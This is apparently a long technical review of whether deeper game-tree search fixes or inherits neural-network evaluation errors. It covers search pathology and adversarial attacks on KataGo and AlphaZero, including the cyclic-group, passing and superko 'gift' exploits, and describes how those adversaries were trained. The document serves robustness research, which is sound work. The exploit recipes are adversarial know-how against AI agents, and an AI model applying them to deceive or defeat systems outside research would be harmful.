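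In *Pathology on Game Trees*, Nau (1980) proved that deeper search can bring move choice closer to random in an infinite family of artificial games. Wherever a choice matters in these games, m moves are correct and n are wrong. If the evaluation makes independent errors at different positions, then for almost every such evaluation, and all but a few combinations of m and n, the chance of a correct choice approaches m/(m + n), the success rate of random play, as the search gets deeper, unless it reaches the end of the game. This happens because deeper searches more often give all the moves the same value, so the program has to guess.

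The errors in that theorem are equally frequent at all depths, which may seem to bias the result against deeper search. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, therefore studied a game in which positions become easier to evaluate towards the end. The game, which Judea Pearl had invented to analyse search methods, is played on a grid of squares that each hold a random 0 or 1. One player cuts the board in half vertically and throws one half away, the other does the same horizontally, and they continue until a single square decides the winner. An obvious way to evaluate a position is to count the remaining 1s. A player who compares these counts after each possible move chooses correctly 95% of the time three moves before the end, but 58.8% of the time fifteen moves before the end.

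At fifteen moves from the end, the share of correct choices fell from 58.8% with a search one move deep to 50.1% with a search thirteen moves deep, even though the deeper search reached positions where the count is a much better guide. A search fourteen moves deep chose correctly 100% of the time, because it could work out the result exactly. The decline before that point weakens one of the arguments for repair, because it shows that deeper search can fail to help even when later positions are much easier to evaluate.

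Nau then changed how the board was filled, so that positions close together in the tree tended to be similarly strong, as they are in chess. The pathology disappeared, and with fourteen moves left, the share of correct choices rose from about 88% at depth one to 98% at depth twelve.

In *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983), the number of options at each turn also mattered. In Pearl's game with five moves left and two options at each turn, searching three moves deep instead of one raised the share of correct choices from 84% to 89%. With six options, the same deeper search lowered the share from 67.5% to 63.8%. In the version with similar neighbours, more options did no harm.

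Pearl had another explanation for why real games behave better. He calculated that in games of this kind, the evaluation error must shrink by more than half with each extra level of search to avoid the pathology, which is hard to achieve. But the problem vanished when he let some lines end early. Chess has many such endings, and a search that reaches one gets an exact result. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013) supported this idea experimentally. Searching deeper made a program play worse when it recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it recognised them at several levels.

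Pearl's explanation is less reassuring for a search that averages values. The early endings that keep deeper search from making minimax worse are much the same as the traps that UCT missed in chess. Minimax passes a proven loss up the tree at once, while an averaging search first has to concentrate its visits on the line that leads to it.

### How far the pathology reaches into real games

*When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) later brought the separate explanations together. Nguyen and Ramanujan take three factors from it, all of which affect how often moves end up tied. Choosing among many options pushes values towards the extremes, a coarse evaluation leaves fewer distinct values for telling moves apart, and similarity between neighbouring positions keeps good and bad parts of the tree distinct.

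Nau and colleagues also looked for the effect in real games and found it in some situations in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a one-player sliding-tile puzzle. They describe it as more common than researchers had thought. But it affected particular kinds of positions rather than whole games, and deeper search plainly helps in chess as a whole.

The evidence so far concerns minimax. For Monte Carlo tree search, the main evidence comes from Nguyen and Ramanujan's artificial games. In a won position in these games, one move is always correct, and each of the others loses with a probability they call the critical rate. A higher rate makes the game less forgiving, and at a rate of 1 every other move loses.

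They ran UCT on 500 games for each combination of settings, with 10 to 100,000 visits. To make the evaluations realistic, they sampled from the distribution of values that Stockfish gives to won and lost chess positions. At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse choices for every exploration constant and number of moves per position they tested. At 0.9, the effect was clearest when there were many moves and the search explored widely. At 0.5, it almost disappeared. UCT also showed few signs of it in the small games of Pearl's type that they could test. So the effect requires rather special conditions, but not the enormous exploration constant in their proof.

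Those conditions also occur outside artificial games. Using Stockfish for evaluation, Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated that 40 to 50% of the chess positions they sampled had a critical rate above 0.9. But the rate varies between positions in real chess, while in their artificial games it is the same everywhere. They measured chess and Othello but not Go. In Go, the critical rate is probably high when two large groups are racing to capture each other, since one wasted move can lose the game, and low in quiet positions.

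Two differences make it hard to apply the result to KataGo. Nguyen and Ramanujan tested UCT, which has no priors and spreads its visits much more evenly than a search guided by a policy head. They also drew a separate evaluation for each position, which made the errors independent, whereas the errors behind a blind spot are correlated across positions. Similar true values among related positions protect against the pathology because they help the search distinguish good parts of the tree from bad ones, but similar errors make it worse because no other evaluation contradicts the first wrong one.

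Researchers can distinguish the two failures by raising the visit count while keeping the networks frozen, and Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend a check of this kind to anyone who uses such a search. The share of right moves stays flat if the agent merely inherits its errors, and falls if the search makes play worse. KataGo improves with extra visits, both in ordinary play and against the attack by Wang and colleagues, so there is no sign that search makes it worse in general, though it may in a few positions.

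## KataGo's losses with cyclic groups as its search grows

The most thorough tests of whether deeper search repairs or inherits value-network errors use KataGo and cyclic groups, which are connected groups of stones that form a large ring. Researchers kept the networks frozen and raised the search from a single visit to a billion. Such rings seldom matter in normal play. Wu estimates, in the discussion below the online explainer *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. Wang and colleagues produced them regularly by training a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo.

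### Training the adversary

The adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim, rather than against itself. It learned only from its own turns, because learning from the victim's turns as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo. The adversary's network started from random weights and had 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the strongest KataGo network of 2022, so one evaluation takes about a fiftieth as much computation.

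Wang and colleagues also changed the search, which normally uses one network for both players. The adversary's search uses its own network on its own turns, but on the victim's turns it samples a move from the probabilities given by KataGo's policy head. The attacker therefore must be able to run KataGo's network on chosen positions, but doesn't need to read its weights. Sampling models a victim without search almost exactly, but underestimates the strength of one that searches. A more accurate version runs a full KataGo search at every victim turn in the tree, which multiplies the computation by the victim's visit count. In the main matches, the adversary used the sampling version with 600 visits per move.

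A random network would lose almost every game to a strong opponent, so the adversary trained against progressively stronger versions of KataGo in 28 stages. In the first eleven, it played successive KataGo networks without search, from a weak early one to the strongest of 2022. The remaining stages kept that last network and raised its visits in steps from 2 to 131,072. The adversary moved to the next stage once it won more than half of its games, or more than three-quarters in the later stages. During this training, KataGo also had a patch against the earlier passing trick.

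The whole run took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo and about a million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million.

Search protected KataGo from the adversary's early attacks, but training against search led the adversary to an attack that search didn't protect against. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, reviewed sample games from all stages of training. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was beating victims that didn't search by leaving a large group short of liberties among many kos and half-captured stones. The group was usually not a ring, and KataGo could often have saved it until the last move. This attack almost never won against victims using 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps the adversary mostly attacked rings, but it still struggled against search until nearly 500 million steps. Then it began to produce rings that were already beyond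 saving several moves before the capture, and its win rate against 4,096 visits rose sharply.

### One game from the opening to the capture

Pelrine annotated a typical game in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. The record is on the *Game analysis* page of the project's website.

The adversary opened badly, and by move 9 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90%. At move 20 the adversary started a small square group, which any strong player would call dead, in one quarter of the board. Elsewhere it played close to the edges and left the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspects that this helps the adversary later, because KataGo is then so strong in the centre that it ignores moves there.

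KataGo's stones formed a ring around the small group. At move 74, the adversary began using its seemingly dead stones to surround the ring from outside, which took more than 100 moves. KataGo could still have saved the ring at move 189 with a simple move that Pelrine thought even someone who had played for only a few months might find, but it played elsewhere. The ring could no longer escape, and KataGo lost by 83.5 points after another 109 moves.

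In most such games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it. By then the game has usually been lost for several moves. The adversary's estimates are less confident and change much more slowly.

In some games KataGo's estimate of its winning chances swings back and forth. With 4,096 visits, it gave itself a 91% chance at move 248 of one game, less than 1% at move 250, and more than 99% at move 254. The estimate was below 1% at move 266, at 99% two moves later, and below 1% again at move 272, just before the adversary captured the ring. A ko fight was going on at the time, in which players make threats elsewhere that the opponent has to answer, and each threat delays the capture a little. A search of fixed size may then find the capture on one turn and miss it on the next. If so, finding it once doesn't help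 KataGo for long, because its networks stay the same and the search has to find the capture again.

### A weak player with one strong attack

The adversary won all 1,000 games against KataGo playing without search, but it plays Go badly. Tony Wang, a novice on the team, beat the adversary twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. On KGS, an online Go server, it played more than 2,300 games against the public and was ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. These results may understate its strength, because it predicted its human opponents' moves with KataGo's network, which is a poor model of a beginner. However, *Human games*, another page of the project's website, argues that a better model would hardly have helped, because the attack transfers poorly even between different KataGo networks. The adversary's wins against KataGo therefore come from a specific error in KataGo, not from better play in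 general.

People can exploit the same error without computer help. After studying the adversary's games, Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits per move, and he won six of nine games against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits per move. He also won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo version that was then the strongest program on KGS. He captured the ring in the remaining game too, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

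*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes a method in which the attacker makes a small group inside the program's area, with barely enough room to live, and lets the program surround it. The attacker then loosely surrounds that ring of stones and fills its liberties one by one. A normal count suggests that the attacker is losing this race, and the program keeps playing elsewhere.

Pelrine also won after giving JBXKata005 nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a top professional would beat practically anyone. By comparison, when Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026, he received two extra stones, according to technews's *シン・ジンソがKataGoに勝った夜、人間の囲碁はまだ終わっていないのか* (2026). The attack now seems to be common knowledge among professionals. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the former world champion Ke Jie said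 that people can beat the best programs by deliberately playing like a fool, even when the program has a nine-stone advantage. The article doesn't mention rings, but his description fits the cyclic attack.

These wins make it unlikely that the adversary found only a few exact move sequences that confuse one network. Pelrine's stones were never in exactly the same places as the adversary's, and unlike the adversary, he did not use KataGo's policy head to predict its moves.

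Other Go programs also make this error. Without any further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, with up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, with 80,000. Even the best human players almost never beat these programs, and the adversary won these games while predicting its opponents' moves with KataGo's network instead of theirs. Tseng and colleagues later trained a program with a transformer network, and the original adversary won 2.5% of its games against it at 512 visits.

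Wu gave cyclic test positions to the networks of Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo (another replication of AlphaZero) and found that all three misjudged them as badly as KataGo did. He attributes the adversary's low win rates against other programs mainly to the fact that it trained only against KataGo. Programs also differ in which move they prefer when several are good, and some of those preferences may disrupt the attack by accident. The adversary's win rate can therefore be low even when a program's value head is badly wrong.

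As the adversary got better at beating strong KataGo networks, it began to lose to a much weaker one from early in KataGo's training. Pelrine thinks the weak network evaluated the positions no more accurately than the strong ones, but made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, some of which happened to save the threatened group.

### Win rates at higher visit counts

The main results concern the strongest KataGo network of 2022, without the patch against passing. Later networks have trained on cyclic positions and resist this adversary, but not newly trained adversaries.

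| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Games the adversary won | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 96–98% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

The intervals, calculated from the numbers of games, leave little doubt that KataGo does better with ten million visits than with 4,096. But chance could easily produce the difference between one million and ten million visits in matches of 50 games. KataGo also ran on 1,024 processor threads at ten million visits, compared with 10 at one million, and the extra threads may have weakened its play slightly.

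Search helps KataGo much less here than in ordinary games. Its win rate rose from 2.7% to 28% over eleven doublings of the visit count, a gain of about 460 Elo points. Each doubling therefore added about 40 points, compared with nearly 200 in ordinary matches at up to 512 visits. This comparison is rough, because the gains in ordinary play may also shrink at higher visit counts. If KataGo kept gaining 40 points per doubling, it would need about 160 million visits per move to win half its games against an opponent that beginners can beat. On high-end consumer hardware, that would take more than 16 hours per move.

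Better judgement may not explain all of this slow improvement, and Wang and colleagues name three other possible causes. The adversary's low-compute search models KataGo as playing without search, so its predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. The adversary also never trained against a KataGo using more than 131,072 visits, so one using ten million is an unfamiliar opponent. KataGo may also build fewer rings when it searches more, without judging them any better.

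Some evidence suggests that the adversary's wrong predictions of KataGo's replies matter. Wang and colleagues tested an older version of the adversary, which had trained against KataGo at no more than 256 visits, with both kinds of search. With the search that uses less compute, it won less often as KataGo's visits increased. With the other, which predicts KataGo's replies by running KataGo's own search, it won every game, but the compute required limited these tests to fairly low visit counts.

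Pelrine looked at 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, nine of which the adversary lost. In five of those nine, the adversary had trapped a ring and was winning, but then made a mistake that let the ring escape. It found the winning move in all five positions when its search modelled KataGo as searching too, with between 10 and 100,000 visits depending on the position. Winning those games would have raised its score from 41 out of 50 to 46. KataGo deserves some credit for finding the escapes, but it had got into a lost position in more than 90% of the games.

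A drop in the number of rings is a less likely explanation, at least at low visit counts. Pelrine examined ten games that KataGo won with 1,600 visits and found a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, in every one. In four of them, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but didn't. In the other six, KataGo broke through the surrounding stones, often with moves that a player who is far ahead might make anyway.

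### Searching the same positions for longer

Wang and colleagues tested single positions instead of whole games to remove the effects of the adversary's predictions and KataGo's tendency to form rings. They took ten games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had lost to the older adversary. In each, Pelrine identified the last position from which KataGo could still have won with best play on both sides. The researchers then searched that position again with the same network and more visits, and recorded which move KataGo ranked first.

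Many positions have moves that only postpone the decision, such as threats the opponent must answer. Pelrine therefore chose positions where the right and wrong moves were fairly clear, and marked moves that settled nothing as inconclusive. The team later tested six more positions where the capture came only three moves after KataGo's mistake.

| Visits | Ten decisive positions: right | Inconclusive | Wrong | Six three-move traps: right |
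|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The most direct evidence that deeper search repairs these errors comes from tests on 16 positions, with the same networks throughout and no opponent whose mistakes could have helped. With about 300 times as many visits as in the original games, KataGo found the right move in 13 of them. It also found the right move in the last three-move trap, but only with 2.5 million visits, after failing with one million.

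KataGo's choices didn't improve steadily with more visits. In one position it preferred the right move at 50,000 visits, an inconclusive one at 100,000, and the right one again at 250,000. Tree search has a random element, so one search at each visit count isn't enough to tell a real reversal from chance.

The sample is also small, with only sixteen positions, because each one needs careful analysis by an expert, and a human judged which moves were right. Pelrine left out positions with many postponing moves, which may have excluded some of the hardest ones for a search, since such moves delay the capture. But every position comes from a game in which KataGo had already chosen wrongly with 1,600 visits, so all of them are harder than an average position with a ring.

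The three-move traps take a surprising amount of search. If each player has 150 legal moves, there are about 3.4 million possible three-move sequences. KataGo's search is designed to avoid trying them all, and for most of these traps it needed far fewer visits. In the worst case, however, it needed between 1 million and 2.5 million, not much less than an unguided search would need.

### Captures further away

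Against a deeper search, an adversary can set traps that take more moves to complete. Wang and colleagues measured this by counting the moves from KataGo's last chance to win until the earliest possible capture of its cyclic group. They compared 25 games that KataGo lost with 1,600 visits to 25 that it lost with ten million. The average distance was 6.36 moves at 1,600 visits and 8.36 at ten million (p = 0.014). Six of the games at 1,600 visits had a distance of three moves, while none at ten million had a distance below five.

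Searching two moves deeper takes 25 times as much work if the search has to consider five plausible moves at each turn. The adversary still used only 600 visits per move.

It's less clear why the distance grew, because KataGo in the second group had more visits and also faced the fully trained adversary instead of the older version. Wang and colleagues think the adversary learned to prefer deeper traps during its extra training. But the distance may also have grown because the sample includes only losses, and the games KataGo won with ten million visits were probably those with the shallowest traps. Wang and colleagues consider this effect too small to matter, since the adversary won about three-quarters of the games.

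The distances in the first group add up to 159 moves. Without the six three-move games, roughly the share that KataGo would win at ten million visits, the other 19 games average about 7.4 moves. In this extreme case, selection alone could explain about half of the difference.

In the hardest test, Wang and colleagues took five positions from randomly chosen games that KataGo, searching with a million visits, had lost to the fully trained adversary. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win its game. They gave the same network a billion visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five positions. They estimate that a billion visits is about a hundred times what programs use in typical computer tournaments.

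KataGo failed on all five positions, but a sample this small is compatible with a true failure rate as low as about 50%. These positions are also a selection of hard cases, because KataGo had already failed on them with a million visits. This helps explain how KataGo can win 28% of its games with ten million visits yet solve none of these positions with a billion. It can win a game without finding the last saving move if it defends the ring earlier, deliberately or by accident, or if the adversary makes mistakes.

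### What each side can claim

Supporters of repair can point out that deeper search can correct KataGo's error about rings. With the same networks, more visits turned wrong moves into right ones in most of the 16 positions, and KataGo won more games. Some of these searches were small enough to be practical, since 50,000 or 100,000 visits were enough for about half of the ten decisive positions.

But all 16 positions come from games against the older adversary, which had trained against no more than 256 visits. The fully trained version had trained against up to 131,072 visits, and the positions from its games remained unsolved at a billion visits. Deeper search works fairly well against an opponent that doesn't adapt, but one that trains against the deeper search can take back much of the gain. This favours the view that KataGo inherits the error at any number of visits people can practically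 run.

The results give less evidence about how the error survives. Shared error can't fully explain a loss to a three-move trap, because KataGo's value head correctly evaluates the position as lost once the adversary has captured the ring. A search that followed the right three moves would reach that evaluation, so the search must have visited those moves too rarely or mixed the few correct evaluations with too many wrong ones.

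The adversary makes two moves in such a trap, as in the earlier example with two surprising moves. With that example's values and KataGo's rule for untried moves, even priors of about 3 to 5% for each move would delay the discovery to between 50,000 and 2.5 million visits, the range in which KataGo solved the traps.

In the deeper positions, many more of the evaluations come from before the capture, where the value head still rates the ring as safe, so shared error could matter more. The published tests record only KataGo's top-ranked move, which would be the same whether the prior or the value head was the main obstacle. A more informative test, like the one Maharaj and colleagues ran on Leela's chess puzzle, would play the first moves of the refutation on the board, search again from there, and count how many of them the search needs before its estimate reverses. If one move is enough,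 the prior for that move was the obstacle. If the estimate stays above 99% until the ring is almost captured, the value head is mainly at fault.

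## Blind spots only a few moves deep

The length of the refutation can't fully explain why search fails to repair some errors. In the games that KataGo lost with ten million visits per move, the adversary could capture the ring about eight moves after KataGo's last chance to save it. If that distance were the main obstacle, a modest search should repair any error that the opponent can punish within one to three moves. Researchers have found several such errors in KataGo. One disappears with 32 visits per move, but others persist with hundreds.

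### A pass that loses the game

Before they trained the adversary that captures rings, Wang and colleagues trained a simpler one that played only against KataGo without search. Its training took about 92,000 games and 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games.

The adversary secures one corner and leaves some stones in the areas KataGo surrounds. A human would call those stones dead. After both players pass, the computer counts the board as it stands, so the adversary gets points for its corner, but KataGo gets none for an area that still has enemy stones in it.

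In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed in 247 and lost them all. It won the other three, in which it did not pass. After KataGo's final move, the value head always gave it a winning chance above 99.5%, although it won only 1.2% of the games. The network also predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, while the average result was a loss by 86.3, an error of about 221 points on a board with 361 intersections. The adversary's much smaller network estimated its own chance of winning at 98.6%, close to the true 98.8%, so a network can learn to evaluate these positions.

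Without search, KataGo plays the move with the highest prior, so the pass comes from the policy head. The value head's error starts to matter when KataGo searches, because the first visit to the pass returns the value head's estimate of a near-certain win. The next visits try the opponent's replies. Once a visit tries the opponent's pass, the game ends and the rules give an exact result, a loss for KataGo. The search then keeps choosing that reply because a win is the opponent's best possible result, and each repetition adds another loss to the average value of KataGo's pass.

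One evaluation of +0.99 and one of −1 average about zero, while KataGo's other moves look like near-certain wins, so the pass's value falls behind theirs almost immediately. But KataGo normally plays the most visited move, which delays the switch to another move at very low visit counts. If the pass received the first four visits, another move needs five to overtake it, so KataGo can find the loss in an eight-visit search and still pass.

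The measured results fit this account, provided that the adversary predicts KataGo's replies correctly. Wang and colleagues tested two versions of the adversary's search, each with 200 visits. When KataGo had eight visits, the less accurate version, which models KataGo as playing without search, won only 15% of games, while the more accurate version, which runs KataGo's own search, won 88%. Most of the apparent repair at eight visits therefore came from the adversary mispredicting KataGo's replies. At 16 visits, however, even the more accurate version won only 8% of its games, and at 32 visits neither version could exploit KataGo. Giving the less accurate version more visits did not help.

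Search also defends against much cruder attacks. Wang and colleagues wrote a program that plays random legal moves near the edge of the board and passes whenever that would win. Playing White, it won 45% of its games against the strongest KataGo network of 2022 when KataGo played without search. It usually won because both sides passed early and White's compensation for moving second decided the game. An older KataGo network, from about a quarter of the way through training, also played without search and lost every game to this program and to another that plays random moves anywhere on the board. With four visits of search, both KataGo networks became much harder to beat in this way.

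Wang and colleagues tested whether passing caused the losses by changing KataGo's code so that it could pass only if it had no legal moves outside territory that the opponent could never take. The adversary then lost all 1,600 games. But the patch causes a different blunder in seki, a standoff where whoever moves first loses stones and passing can be the right choice. In one such position, KataGo with 128 visits passed and won by 8.5 points, while the patched version had to move and lost by 25.5. More search can't repair this mistake, because the patch removes the pass after the search has finished.

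### Whether the scoring rule is to blame

Wu, who posts as lightvector, objected to the passing result in a 2022 forum thread, *Ars Technica article about go*. He wrote that the attack depends on Tromp-Taylor scoring, a strict computer rule under which dead stones count as alive unless someone captures them. Human players agree at the end of a game which stones are dead and remove them, so the attack would not work under any rules that people use. He added that it worked only when the network played with no search or very little. He concluded that the result has little practical interest for Go players.

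Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on and that they had configured it to use. KataGo's training varies the rules from game to game, and the network receives the current rules as part of its input. Wu himself estimated that the rules used in these matches made up a few percent of the training data, or as much as 10 to 20% ignoring rule differences that shouldn't affect this attack. KataGo's optional features for passing more like a human were turned off.

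The match rules were also a little more lenient than Wu's description suggests. Before counting, the computer removed dead stones from inside groups that no sequence of enemy moves could capture. Instead of capturing every dead stone, KataGo could therefore have made the surrounding groups secure in this way before it passed.

This trick is still a reasonable test of search and value errors, even though Wu is right that a human opponent gains nothing from it in an ordinary game. The search scores finished games by exactly the same rule as the match, so KataGo's model of the game was correct but its evaluation was wrong. Wu also called the result legitimate as a finding about the robustness of machine learning.

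### An attack on AlphaZero

Search protected AlphaZero much less against a trained adversary than it protected KataGo against the passing trick. Around the same time, Finbarr Timbers and colleagues developed a method that trains an opponent to beat an agent, in order to estimate how badly the agent can lose. As in the cyclic attack on KataGo, the victim gets more visits as training goes on. They applied the method to a private replica of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 800 visits this replica plays at a level between that of the world's 300th-best human and slightly above that of the best.

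According to Wang and colleagues, the adversary won 90% of its games against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits. The 800 visits therefore improved AlphaZero's performance by about 275 Elo points. That is a small gain for this agent, which becomes about 1,040 points stronger in ordinary play when its visits increase from 800 to 16,000. Because these results cover whole games, we can't tell from them how many moves it took to punish AlphaZero's mistakes.

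In principle, an 800-visit search can still choose a move that loses to a single reply. Suppose an agent considers a pass that loses at once if the opponent also passes, and all 800 visits go through that pass. The first 500 try other replies, and the value head returns +1 each time. The remaining 300 try the opponent's pass and return −1. The average is (500 − 300)/800, or 0.25, so the losing move still has a positive value even though the last 300 visits all found the refutation.

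How likely this is depends on two priors. If the policy head gives the opponent's pass a low prior, the search finds the refutation late. If it gives the agent's own pass a prior close to 1, the alternatives get hardly any visits in the meantime. With KataGo's exploration constant of 1.1, an untried move with a prior of 0.001 has an exploration bonus of about 0.03 after 800 visits. Even after the pass's average value has dropped below that of the alternatives, one of them still has to overtake it in visits before the agent will play it.

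AlphaZero lost at 800 visits while KataGo resisted the passing trick at 32, and this may be partly because their adversaries were trained differently. The adversary that beat KataGo by passing never practised against a victim that searched, while the one that beat AlphaZero did. Some indirect evidence suggests that such practice would not have helped much against KataGo. When Tseng and colleagues later trained new adversaries, they switched on the patch against passing only while the victim had fewer than 100 visits, because the trick had appeared against victims with few visits.

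### The gift attack

In the passing attack, the opponent ends the game with a single move. Tseng and colleagues found an error in KataGo's strongest network from the end of 2023 that takes slightly more moves to punish. The network had already trained on cyclic positions for a year. They call their attack the gift attack because it gets KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. It won 91% of games when KataGo had 512 visits per move, which they estimate is eight times as many as KataGo needs for superhuman play.

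The trick uses superko, the ban on recreating an earlier position. KataGo has one stone in a small space next to an adversary group that is nearly dead. It adds a second stone, and the adversary captures both. KataGo cannot capture one stone back, because that would recreate the position from before it added its second stone. It has to play somewhere else, and the adversary uses the extra move to make a second eye, which saves the group that should have died.

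If KataGo could recapture, the three moves would restore the old position with the adversary to play. For KataGo, the exchange would amount to a pass, which does little harm when a player is far ahead and has nothing urgent to do. This may explain why KataGo considers such a pointless move. KataGo played here under positional superko, which forbids the recapture because it compares only the stones on the board. Situational superko also compares whose turn it is, and would allow the recapture because the turn has changed.

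The project's web page *Positional adversarial training* describes a game in which KataGo, with 512 visits, estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless. At move 263 the adversary made an eye at the top of the board, and from then on offering stones there would save the adversary's group. KataGo gave the stones away at move 344. The adversary captured them at move 345 and secured its second eye at move 347. KataGo still appeared to be winning, but it made the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

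Between moves 263 and 344, KataGo avoided the fatal mistake on 40 turns. The adversary can win even if the search fails only once or twice in a long game. If KataGo had a 6% chance of making the mistake on each of 40 turns, it would make it at least once in about 92% of games. The real chance surely varies from turn to turn, but a 91% win rate for the adversary is compatible with a search that avoids the mistake most of the time.

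Wu found that the network's raw predictions for these positions stay the same when he changes the superko rule. The network receives both the rule and a map of the moves that superko currently forbids, but neither input has the effect it should. His explanation is that the choice of superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. The shape in the gift attack also appears fairly often in normal games, where a different order of moves makes it harmless, and the network seems to have learned that it is always harmless. According to Tseng and colleagues, Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudge these positions too, so the error existed before anyone exploited it.

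The search therefore applies the rules exactly, but the network has only learned an approximation of them. When the search follows the gift and the capture, it correctly excludes the recapture as illegal. But the value head gives the position a good score, as if KataGo could recapture. The search probably has to reach at least the adversary's next move, which makes the second eye, before the value head scores the group as alive.

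More search helps KataGo against this adversary, whose win rate falls as KataGo's visits rise above 512. It falls faster than the win rates of the best cyclic attacks. This may be partly because the adversary never trained against more than 512 visits. But Tseng and colleagues also trained a cyclic adversary against KataGo networks from the same period, mostly with 512 visits or fewer, and it still won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. So the training limit can't explain the whole difference.

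Pelrine, the Go expert who had copied the cyclic attack, also learned the gift attack. He beat KataGo with it at one visit per move, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. He built the right shapes easily, but KataGo did not offer the stones. *Positional adversarial training* suggests that the attacker also has to balance the rest of the board. If another move looks much more valuable, KataGo plays it instead of the gift. If the search spends too many visits near the gift, it finds the refutation. The range of positions where the attack works narrows as the visit count rises, and the trained adversary can apparently reach those positions far more reliably than a person can.

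### How much the length of the refutation explains

One of the cyclic attacks found by Tseng and colleagues also has a very short refutation. They trained this adversary against a KataGo network that had already had nine rounds of training against other adversaries. The adversary surrounds a ring of KataGo's stones, leaving many of its own stones open to immediate capture, then threatens to cut the ring at a point where two pairs of KataGo's stones face each other across a gap. KataGo could save the ring by capturing some of the loose stones. Instead it fills the gap, which uses up one of the ring's last liberties, and the adversary captures the ring almost at once.

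| Error | Moves in the refutation | Effect of more visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo passes too early | 1 | The adversary wins 88% at 8 visits, 8% at 16, and can't exploit KataGo at 32 |
| KataGo fills the gap in its ring | about 1 | The adversary wins 81% at 512 visits and 4% at 4,096 |
| KataGo gives away two stones | 3 | The adversary wins 91% at 512 visits and fewer games above that |
| KataGo misses a three-move capture of its ring | 3 | KataGo finds the right move with between 50,000 and 2.5 million visits |

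Among the errors that involve rings, longer refutations take more search. At 4,096 visits, KataGo largely stops losing to the attack in which the capture is almost immediate. The three-move traps took at least ten times as many visits, and some positions from games against the fully trained adversary remained unsolved at a billion. However, the networks also differ between these cases, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of refutation length.

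The length of the refutation explains much less about how much search is needed when the errors are of different kinds. The gift and the three-move ring traps have refutations of the same length, but the ring traps seem to need far more search. The passing trick and the attack on the gap in the ring can both be refuted in about one move, but the passing trick fails at 32 visits, while the gap attack still wins most games at 512.

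Priors are the most likely reason. Nobody has published the priors for these refutations, but the visit counts limit what they can be. A search of 16 visits can try at most 16 moves, and a hundred or more are often legal. If it finds the opponent's pass in nearly every game, the policy head must already rank that pass among the opponent's most likely replies. In the gift attack, the opponent captures two stones and then makes an eye, both ordinary moves that the policy head should suggest. To punish an error about a ring, the opponent must attack a group that the network rates as safe, and the earlier calculation showed that priors of 3 to 5% for two such moves would be enough to explain the delay.

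The rules also help more when a line of play ends the game. After two passes, the search gets an exact result. After the gift or the capture of a ring, the game continues, and the search still depends on the value head's estimate to reflect the change. The value head seems to do this well once a ring has left the board or a group has two clear eyes, so this dependence probably matters less than the priors.

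The gap between the gift attack and the ring traps may also be smaller than it looks. Wang and colleagues took the ring traps from games that KataGo had already lost with 1,600 visits, so the sample leaves out every three-move trap that a search of that size avoided. The gift attack figures come from whole games, in which KataGo had to avoid the mistake on dozens of turns. A fair comparison would test the same network on single positions of both kinds, without selecting those it had already failed, and count the visits it needs to avoid the mistake in each.

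## Search measured against perfect play

A fairer test of search would use positions that the agent hasn't already failed and score its moves against exact answers. Both are possible in games, or parts of games, that a computer can solve completely. Researchers can have the agent choose a move in each position with and without search, then count the mistakes. Unlike the tests on cyclic positions, this requires no adversary to find the errors and no expert to judge them.

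In most of these studies, a mistake is a move that worsens the result under perfect play, for example by turning a win into a draw, so a slow win counts as correct. Even programs that almost never lose can do badly on this measure. *Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025) recounts that when Romein and Bal solved the board game awari, they found that two leading programs that people had thought nearly perfect played a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

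The choice of test positions also matters. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, call an agent a champion if it gets the best possible result from the starting position, and an expert if it finds the best move in every legal position. A champion can win by steering the game towards familiar positions, so its results are weak evidence of how it would play in others.

### Tic-tac-toe

Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe for 500,000 games with 25 visits per move. It soon drew against a perfect opponent, which is the best possible result.

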